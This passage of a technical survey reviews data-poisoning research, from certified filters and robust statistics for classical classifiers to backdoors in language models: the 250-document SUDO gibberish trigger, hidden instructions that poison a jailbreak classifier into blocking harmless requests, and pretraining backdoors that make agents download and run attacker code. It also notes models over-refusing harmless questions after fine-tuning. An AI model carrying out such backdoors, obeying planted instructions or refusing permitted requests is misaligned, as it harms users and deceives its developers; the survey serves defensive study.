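The outlier filter that protected Zhang and colleagues' one-class SVM was tested only against attacks designed without it in mind. Many earlier tests of defenses had the same weakness. From 2017 on, researchers returned to the older ideas of filtering the training data, using robust statistics and having several models vote. They studied how effective these defenses are against attackers who know how they work, and looked for guarantees that cover every possible attack.

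### How much damage a filter lets through

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who discards outliers using two rules and then trains a linear SVM on the rest. The sphere rule removes examples too far from the center of their class. The slab rule does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centers. The attacker adds poisoned examples amounting to a fraction ε of the clean data and may put them anywhere the two rules allow.

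One calculation covers all the attacks that pass the filter. Take any model θ. Let L(θ) be its average hinge loss on the clean data and m(θ) the largest loss it could have on any example the filter accepts. Then

U(θ) = L(θ) + ε · m(θ)

is the most that θ can lose in total, per clean example, whatever the attacker adds. The SVM picks the model with the lowest total loss, so its total can't exceed U(θ). Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ) either.

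Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on anything the filter accepts. With ε = 30%, U is 0.06. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack can make the SVM misclassify more than 6% of the clean data. If the filter accepted examples with a loss of 10, U would be 3.03, which is above 1 and so would not limit the error rate.

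Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest U by repeatedly finding the worst example the filter would accept and adjusting the model to fit it. These examples also make up an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

That happened on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). Even with ε = 30%, the certified error was at most 7% and 10% respectively, and no attack tried caused more than 4%. On two text datasets, the Enron spam collection and IMDB reviews, the gap between the bound and the attack was wide. The attack still raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. IMDB has 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, so the filter leaves the attacker a lot of room while the class centers lie close together. The gap also arises because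 the bound doesn't require word counts to be whole numbers, so it allows for attacks that no real text could carry out.

The bound is approximate because it assumes new data resemble the training data and the filter removes no important clean examples. Computing it also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommended it for comparing defenses at the design stage. Their filter used the true class centers, which an operator would have to estimate from poisoned data. On MNIST-1-7, estimated centers were safe with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centers, which rotated the slab, and the error reached 40%.

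### Poison that looks ordinary

The same researchers then tried to get past five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang described the attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), and a journal version followed in 2022.

| Filter | What it discards | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | examples far from their class center | the attacker searches only within the permitted distance |
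| Slab | examples far from their center along the line between centers | the same |
| Loss | examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | the model has more reason to fit a cluster than a single point |
| SVD | examples far from the main directions of variation | the cluster pulls one of these directions toward itself |
| k-NN | examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | the poisoned examples are each other's neighbors |

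The SVD filter works much like the backbone detector that chaff had misled in 2008, and it fails for a similar reason.

An attacker can cluster the poison with almost no loss of effect. Koh and colleagues proved that if the filter's permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, copies of just two examples, one per class, can achieve any result that a more varied set could. Roughly speaking, the poison affects a linear SVM through the sum of the poisoned examples' features, so the attacker can replace several examples with copies of their average. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help, because the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

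Koh and colleagues used three methods to find the two examples. The influence attack follows the gradient, as in the 2012 attack on SVMs, but after each step it moves the example back to the nearest point that passes the L2 and slab filters. The other two methods start with a decoy, a model that makes many mistakes on the test data but fits the clean training data reasonably well. They found decoys by training models on the clean data plus mislabeled test examples. The KKT attack then solves directly for poison that would make the SVM learn the decoy. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the example that the current model fits worst, choosing only from examples that the decoy fits well.

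The table gives the test error with 3% poison against whichever filter did best.

| Attack | Error on Enron | Time to reach 17% on Enron | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – | 12% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

As in the 2012 attack, the error far exceeded Kearns and Li's unavoidable minimum, which is 3% here. The decoys contributed to this, since without them the loss filter held the min-max attack to 10% error on Enron. Penalizing large SVM weights more heavily limits the influence of any one example, but with the L2 filter it generally increased the error, because the SVM then had more trouble fitting the clean data alongside the poison.

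The attacks barely affected MNIST-1-7, as the 2017 bound predicts, but raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other four filters did not. The filters were automatic, so a person might still have noticed that a poisoned email was a jumble of words.

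The five filters did not include Cretu and colleagues' time slices or RONI. To get past the time slices, the attacker would also have to spread the cluster over many of them, which would take longer but require no extra examples.

### Why medians fail in many dimensions

The medians in ANTIDOTE resist extreme values in a single feature, but small errors in many features add up. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the examples are poison with huge values in every feature. The median of each feature then moves to about the 56th percentile of the clean data, an error of 0.14. Over d features, the distance from the true center is 0.14 · √d, which is 1.0 for the 54 links ANTIDOTE monitored but 14 for 10,000 features.

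Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the error of most natural extensions of the median can grow as ε√d, where ε is the fraction of poisoned examples and d is the number of features. This includes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. The best possible error for Gaussian data is on the order of ε, whatever the number of features. The Tukey median, which is defined using the data along every direction, achieves this error but is NP-hard to compute.

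Discarding distant examples doesn't solve the problem either. With 10,000 features, a clean example typically lies about 100 units from the center because its many small deviations add up. A poisoned example can therefore lie 100 units away in one chosen direction and be no more distant than the clean ones. If 10% of the examples are poisoned this way, the mean moves by 10 units.

As a group, however, these examples stand out. Clean data have a variance of about 1 in every direction, but the poison adds 0.1 · 0.9 · 100² = 900 in the direction of the attack. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a filter that uses this difference. It finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is too large, it removes examples that lie far out in that direction, then checks again. Here, the clean examples lie about 10 units from the contaminated mean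 along the attack's direction and the poisoned ones about 90, so they are easy to separate.

When no direction has too much variance, the remaining poison can't have moved the mean far. To move the mean by δ, a fraction ε of the examples must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds a variance of roughly δ²/ε. If the filter allows an extra variance of at most 1, δ is at most about √ε, or 0.32 for 10% poison. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features, although that number affects how much data the filter needs to measure the variance reliably. In 2009 Klivans, Long and Servedio removed outliers in a similar way to learn halfspaces. In 2016 two groups found the first efficient methods for estimating means and covariances with this kind of accuracy.

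### Filtering by influence on the model

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied the same filter to trained models. Each training example has a gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. For poison to move the model far, its gradients have to be large and point in a common direction. Sever therefore works in rounds:

1. It trains the model on the current data.
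2. It computes each example's gradient gᵢ and subtracts the average gradient ḡ.
3. It finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most.
4. It scores each example by τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)² and removes those with the highest scores.

If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds a model whose true average gradient is within about σ√ε of zero, regardless of the number of features.

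Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails against Koh and colleagues' attack method, using 96 attack settings. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for other defenses. With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error stayed below 7% in most of these attacks, but six did much more damage. In those six, the SVM at first classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so these emails had a gradient of zero and an unremarkable score. They stood out only after Sever had removed the rest of the poison. With a third round of filtering, the error was at most 7.4% in all six attacks.

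These results are much better than those of the five filters, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Although Diakonikolas and colleagues picked the attack settings that hurt Sever most, the attack method was built to evade other filters. They also added the third round after seeing the attacks succeed, and set the number of emails to remove according to the true amount of poison. With 3% poison, Sever discards about 10% of the training data. The guarantee may not apply to this dataset, because it requires more examples than features and Enron has 4,137 emails and 5,116 features.

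Sever may also be poorly suited to network monitoring. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest, which makes σ large. Lakhina and colleagues had already found this pattern in backbone traffic. An attacker could try to hide poison in those few directions. The 2026 halfspace algorithm by Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues advances the theory but is too slow to replace Sever in practice.

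### Votes that a few examples can't reverse

The simplest guarantee comes from voting. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of k groups using a hash function, which computes a number from the example's content. It trains a separate model on each group and predicts the class with the most votes. An example's group depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one example affects one group, one model and at most one vote.

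Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a request is an attack. Each vote that the attacker changes reduces the lead of 40 by two. After 19 changes the count is 51 to 49, so the result stands. After 20 it is 50 to 50, and a fixed tie rule decides. In general, if the top two classes have n₁ and n₂ votes, the result is safe against

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where t is 1 if the tie rule favors the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, since the new version may land in a different group. With an unfavorable tie rule, the guarantee in this example therefore covers only nine altered examples.

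Cretu and colleagues used their micro-models' votes only to filter the training data, so one bad packet that passed the filter could still poison the final model. Levine and Feizi's method uses its models' vote as the final prediction.

More models mean more votes for the attacker to change, but each model has less data to learn from. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from few examples. At least half of its test images were safe against more than 500 added images, or 0.8% of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, all small photographs that are much harder to learn, and the number there was only nine. If the attacker can change labels but not images, each model can also learn from the other groups' images without their labels. This raised the numbers to over 600 changed labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

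*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. If a learner needs m examples to do well, N examples are enough to train about N/m models, and the attacker has to corrupt a substantial share of those models. The conjecture implies that no defense can beat this by more than a constant factor, provided the models use the most data-efficient learner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) achieves somewhat larger guarantees by dividing the data more finely and using each example in several models.

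Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar guarantee for models trained on random subsamples. If 100 of 60,000 images are poisoned and each model trains on a random 30, only about 5% of the models train on any poisoned images. Dividing the same images into 2,000 groups of 30, with one model per group, would also expose at most 5% of the models. In ordinary bagging, each resample is as large as the full dataset, so nearly every model would train on some poisoned images.

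On MNIST, Jia and colleagues certified correct answers for 91.1% of test images when an attacker could add, remove or alter 100 training images. Levine and Feizi report that their method tolerates more poisoning for the median test image. Its guarantee also holds with certainty, while that of Jia and colleagues, who train on random subsamples, holds only with high probability.

Both guarantees treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could choose the best models to corrupt for each one, but one set of poisoned examples corrupts the same models for all inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues accounted for this in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) by calculating how many predictions an attacker can change at once. The guarantees also cover backdoors, in which a pattern planted in an input triggers the attacker's chosen answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation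 Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the pattern must have no effect without poisoned training data.

For an intrusion detector, the main limitation is that the guarantee covers only a limited number of poisoned examples. If 100 copies of Anagram all reject an exploit, the guarantee covers 49 poisoned packets, but an outsider can easily send 51. Anagram learns from a single packet, so an attacker who knows the hash function could vary some unimportant bytes until each of 51 groups had one poisoned packet. Using 10,000 copies would raise the guarantee to about 5,000 packets, but each copy would see so little traffic that it would reject many harmless requests.

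### Poison aimed at a single input

Kearns and Li's bound on overall error doesn't address whether one particular attack gets through, which is usually all an intruder needs. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studied an adversary who knows the test input and changes part of the training set to make the learner fail on it.

Gao and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how the adversary's budget grows with the training set. If the budget grows more slowly than the training set, for example from 100 changes in 10,000 examples to 1,000 in a million, learning remains possible and the learner can certify its predictions. If the budget stays a fixed share of the data, the adversary can in some cases push the expected error toward 100%. In experiments with four kinds of learner, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to neural networks,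 they noticed that more accurate methods could be more vulnerable.

A targeted adversary can do more damage because it can direct all its changes to the training data at one input. Suppose there are d rare kinds of request, each making up a share η of the training data, and the label of one kind gives no information about the labels of the others. An adversary who can replace a share η of the data waits to see which kind the test request belongs to, then replaces every example of that kind, leaving the learner to guess the label. The adversary can do this for any of the d kinds, so the learner has to guess on a share dη of all requests.

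Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. Suppose an ensemble has four times as many models as the adversary can corrupt. The adversary then controls a quarter of the votes, so the result can be wrong only if at least another quarter of the models are wrong without being corrupted. Each model trains on a number of examples proportional to 1/η. If some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, a model's error is roughly d divided by that number, where d is the VC dimension of the class, so the ensemble's error is also proportional to dη. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) established this as the optimal rate in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*.

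For a linear classifier over PAYL's 256 byte frequencies, d is about 256. With 0.1% poison, dη is about 26%, while the unavoidable error for untargeted poison is 0.1%. Both figures are worst cases, and the constant factors are unknown.

Real traffic seldom fits any simple rule perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) extended the theory to such data and showed that the best achievable extra error grows roughly as √(dη). If dη is 1%, the square root is 10%. Only learners that make some choices at random can achieve this rate, and they can do so even if the adversary sees those choices.

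## What the early work anticipated about poisoning large models, 2018 to 2026

By 2017 researchers had begun to poison neural networks that classify images, and the concern later spread to models trained on billions of pictures and pages from the web. Several of the newer attacks closely resemble earlier attacks on signature generators. But similar attacks can arise independently, and the papers' reference lists confirm only a few of the apparent influences.

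### Correct labels again

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) described an attacker who wants a network to misclassify one test image but can't alter that image. The attacker instead makes small changes to training images that an expert would still label correctly, so the attack is called clean-label poisoning. Because the attacker needs no access to the labeling process, they could put the images online and wait for a program to collect them.

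*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. To make it classify a certain dog as a cat, the attacker picks some cat pictures and changes each one by no more than a small amount. The attacker finds these changes by solving an optimization problem with the training process nested inside it, the same kind of problem that Biggio and colleagues had solved for support vector machines.

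The delusive adversary that Newsome and colleagues described in 2006 also used only correctly labeled samples, but a worm's author could still change the worm after training by dropping the spurious tokens. The red herring attack more closely resembles an attack that lowers a network's accuracy in general. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) discusses one version, in which the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every training image of a class. The network learns the pattern instead of the images' content, so it does badly on new images without the pattern.

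*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) calls attackers of this kind delusive adversaries and cites earlier work that had considered them for classical models. The term is unusual, so it probably came from *Paragraph*. If so, later researchers adopted the name and studied the same threat, but needed new methods for images.

The defense proposed in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, adversarial training, was also new. It teaches a network to give the right answer even if someone alters each image within a set limit, so the network can't rely on a pattern fainter than that limit. The paper reports that this helped against six delusive attacks. A signature generator had no such limit, because a worm's author could fill the free bytes with anything.

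### Collecting training data from strangers

Anyone with a website can contribute to modern datasets, just as any outsider who scanned a few addresses could contribute to Autograph's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and described two ways to exploit this, both of which guarantee that the attacker's content gets into the data.

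The first attack works because many publishers, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, don't distribute a dataset as a fixed file. They may instead give out a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the content. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download decides what the user receives. The second attack targets sites that dataset builders copy at predictable times. An attacker who edits a page just before they copy it gets the edit into the dataset, even if a moderator soon reverses it.

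Integrity checks stop the first attack by comparing each download with a fingerprint of the original. Carlini and colleagues supplied these checks for the most popular download program. They suggested countering the second attack by copying pages in random order, or by holding back new content until trusted moderators have had time to reverse bad edits. Newsome and colleagues had recommended a similar delay, using innocuous traffic that was a month old. Both delays have the same weakness, because waiting doesn't expose content that looks harmless.

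In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their situation was similar to the one with Autograph, but this doesn't show that the earlier work led to the later.

### Filters that learn to block harmless requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, so developers also use separate classifiers to detect jailbreaks. Rapid Response, a method from 2024, keeps such a classifier up to date. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes variants of it, and the classifier trains on the variants as examples of attacks.

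In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider can turn this process against legitimate users, much as in an allergy attack. The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the variants. That model then produces harmless requests of a kind the attacker chose, and the classifier learns to treat them as attacks. The system accepts a sample because of one part and learns from a different part, as in the attacks that Chung and Mok described.

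Huang and colleagues tested the attack on Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta. They generated about 3,000 variants from 900 captured jailbreaks and combined them with 3,000 harmless requests to make the training data. Eighteen poisoned jailbreaks were enough to poison 1% of it. At that level, the classifier blocked every multiple-choice question, 98% of questions about professional law, or at least 95% of requests that mentioned ChatGPT, depending on which the attacker targeted. Without poison, it blocked almost no questions in any of the formats tested.

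The results for everyday requests in general are less clear. The paper's introduction gives a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poison, but the chart of these tests shows 39% to 50% with 5% poison. Huang and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the classifier miss real jailbreaks.

The attack works only if the model that writes the variants obeys the hidden instructions. When the researchers used a model trained to ignore such instructions, false positives on law questions fell from 98% to zero. They warned that attackers could write better instructions than the fixed ones they used. They say Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards, but they didn't test Anthropic's classifiers. They cite the 2012 attack on support vector machines but none of the signature-generator papers, so the link with allergy attacks is only a resemblance.

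### 250 documents

Most early work measured poison as a share of the training data. Research on language models at first did the same, and a 2024 study planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the data. A model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, may train on 260 billion tokens. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not a string in a worm signature.) To control even 0.1% of that data, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens.

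Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight setups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

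The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

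With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these poison fractions:

| Model | Training tokens | Poison fraction | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

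The largest model trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same number of poisoned documents was enough for both. However, the experiment included only three quantities of poison. The results would have been the same if the number of documents needed had grown from 110 to 240, so "near-constant" here means that it grew by a factor of less than 2.5.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A model processes examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, and the attack took more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspected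 that the number of adjustments matters too.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a finished model into an assistant, gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned the switch to German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, learned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, the researchers fitted the formula

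success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 34 out of 100,000. They cautioned that other formulas might fit nearly as well.

Fine-tuning also made Llama refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused 6% of them before fine-tuning, 29% after fine-tuning without poison, and 39% after fine-tuning with 100 poisoned examples. This suggests that refusals shift easily, though the increase was unintended and is not a test of an allergy attack on a language model.

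### Why the malicious-noise bound still holds

Poisoning a model with a constant number of documents doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's bound, which ties unavoidable average error to the poison fraction. At a poison fraction of 0.00016%, the bound allows an error on about one input in 620,000. Prompts with a made-up trigger are much rarer than that in ordinary use, so a model could fail on every one of them and still be within the bound.

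The proof also explains why the poisoned share of the training data can stop mattering. The adversary needs as many false examples of an instance as there are honest ones. Almost no honest document contains the trigger, so the adversary has almost nothing to match, however much clean text the developer adds. The adversary then needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association.

Early detectors had already shown both patterns. An attacker had to outweigh ordinary traffic to poison PAYL but needed only one packet to poison Anagram. A language model poisoned with a rare trigger behaves more like Anagram. This too is a resemblance, not evidence of influence, since the oldest poisoning research that Souly and colleagues cite is from 2017.

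A model's average quality does depend on the fraction of its training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with much larger shares of poison and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. Perplexity rose roughly as a power law, C·ε^a, where ε is the poison fraction. The exponent a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε. In the experiments it wasn't a whole number, which the researchers attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

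Under such a law, a backdoor of 250 documents would not show up in a test of average quality. If 1% poison raised perplexity by 1%, then even with an exponent of only one half, 0.00016% poison would raise it by about 0.01%. Halder and colleagues do cite the older research: the 2012 attack on support vector machines, the filters of Steinhardt and of Koh, and Peter Huber's 1964 work on robust statistics.

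The targeted-poisoning theory from 2021 gives defenders some hope. It showed that a suitable learner can withstand an adversary whose budget grows more slowly than the training set. A constant number of documents meets that condition, so the 250-document result applies to how developers train models today, not to every possible method.

### Larger numbers for harder tasks

The experiment trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Later experiments support the first objection.

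*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that taught Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to make hidden calls to outside tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The attacker also had to keep the poisoned examples from outnumbering the clean ones, because otherwise the model tended to make the hidden calls without the trigger.

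In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a larger Qwen model learned to answer a user called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted as the clean data grew to 400,000 examples. With 500, it weakened once the dataset exceeded 64,000 examples in total, the point above which a batch of 128 contains less than one poisoned example on average. A constant number may therefore be enough only if it is well above the minimum. In another test, with a fixed dataset size, raising the share of poisoned examples first strengthened the effect and then weakened it.

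In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur on a victim's computer without the attacker's help.

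With 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare string, in a single run, the rate fell to 1.4%. These documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The table compares the amounts.

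| Experiment | Stage and behavior | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | pretraining, gibberish | 250 | 0.00016% | succeeded in 13-billion-parameter models |
| Souly and colleagues | fine-tuning, German | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | over 80% of prompts |
| *SilentCall* | fine-tuning, hidden tool calls | about 1,000 | at least 24% | success became common |
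| *Homeopathic Learning* | fine-tuning, German for one name | 1,500 | 0.4% | 42–62% at best |
| Hu and colleagues | pretraining, harmful command | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4%, at least once in 32 attempts |

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the success rate rose from 13% for the smallest model to 52% for the middle size and 93% for the largest. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as the data grow. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle size.

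How well backdoors survive later training is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived, and they credit Souly and colleagues with the same finding, but Souly and colleagues report the opposite. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on German questions with English answers, its backdoor almost disappeared, although this training targeted the planted behavior directly. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, later training on preferred answers weakened the attack but left its success rate above 50%.

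Developers also train models on human judgments of which answer is better. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker can plant a backdoor through this feedback. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining didn't examine how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects an attack's success. It is therefore unclear whether a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for feedback data, regardless of how much clean data there is.

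### Where the old ideas don't fit

Signature generators had no close counterpart to a hidden trigger, which an attacker adds to an input to switch on behavior that the attacker taught the model in advance. A worm instead escaped detection by leaving out its red herrings, which the signature required. The nearest early case may be *Paragraph*'s suggestion of planting made-up tokens in normal traffic months before releasing a worm, but those tokens were meant to make harmless requests look suspicious.

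Retraining also takes far more time and computing power than it once did. NIDES updated its profiles overnight, and Anagram could retrain on cleaned traffic in 33 minutes. Hu and colleagues' largest model, which is small by current standards, took four and a half days on 16 specialized processors before fine-tuning began. A developer who discovers poison therefore can't simply delete it and start again. The time and computing power required also hinder attackers who rely on frequent retraining, such as those who shift a detector's norm a little each week.

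RONI, the spam-filter defense that tests each email by training with and without it, would probably miss backdoors even if the computation it needs weren't a problem. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and 100 are not, removing one of the 250 will probably have no measurable effect. The test would also have to include the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

Certified ensembles have a similar problem. To withstand 250 added documents, the leading answer must be more than 500 votes ahead, so the ensemble needs at least 501 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

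### Filtering and provenance

The remaining option is to keep poison out of the data. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening for poison. They cite the builders of Dolma and FineWeb, two open text collections, on this kind of curation. They trained on FineWeb but added their poison to the already filtered text. Souly and colleagues also put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so neither experiment shows how many would have survived a developer's filters.

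A quality filter should recognize random tokens fairly easily. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents would be harder to recognize, because they read like ordinary technical writing that mentions the trigger and the command. Imitation conversations, which a filter could look for, had a success rate of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the file path. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Victoria Graf and colleagues as evidence that poisoned content can get through realistic web-collection pipelines.

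Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch almost everything. The defender's task is somewhat easier against a backdoor like the gibberish one. A filter that removed 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, too few to work, but the attacker could still get 250 past it by publishing 625. If the filter removed 99%, the attacker would need 25,000, which is a lot for one person to write by hand but manageable with a language model.

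Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues equate with about 0.27% of Dolma. That is over 1,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data. Integrity checks, which confirm that a text is unchanged, and delayed copying, which allows time for review, make such attacks harder, but neither shows that the author was honest.

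For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check commands before they run, for example by isolating the agent or asking a person to approve risky actions. TaintCheck and Vigilante had taken a similar approach to worms, monitoring what an input did to the server instead of judging the input by its bytes. This approach offers less protection when a poisoned model only writes text, such as a slanted answer to a question, because there is no command to stop.
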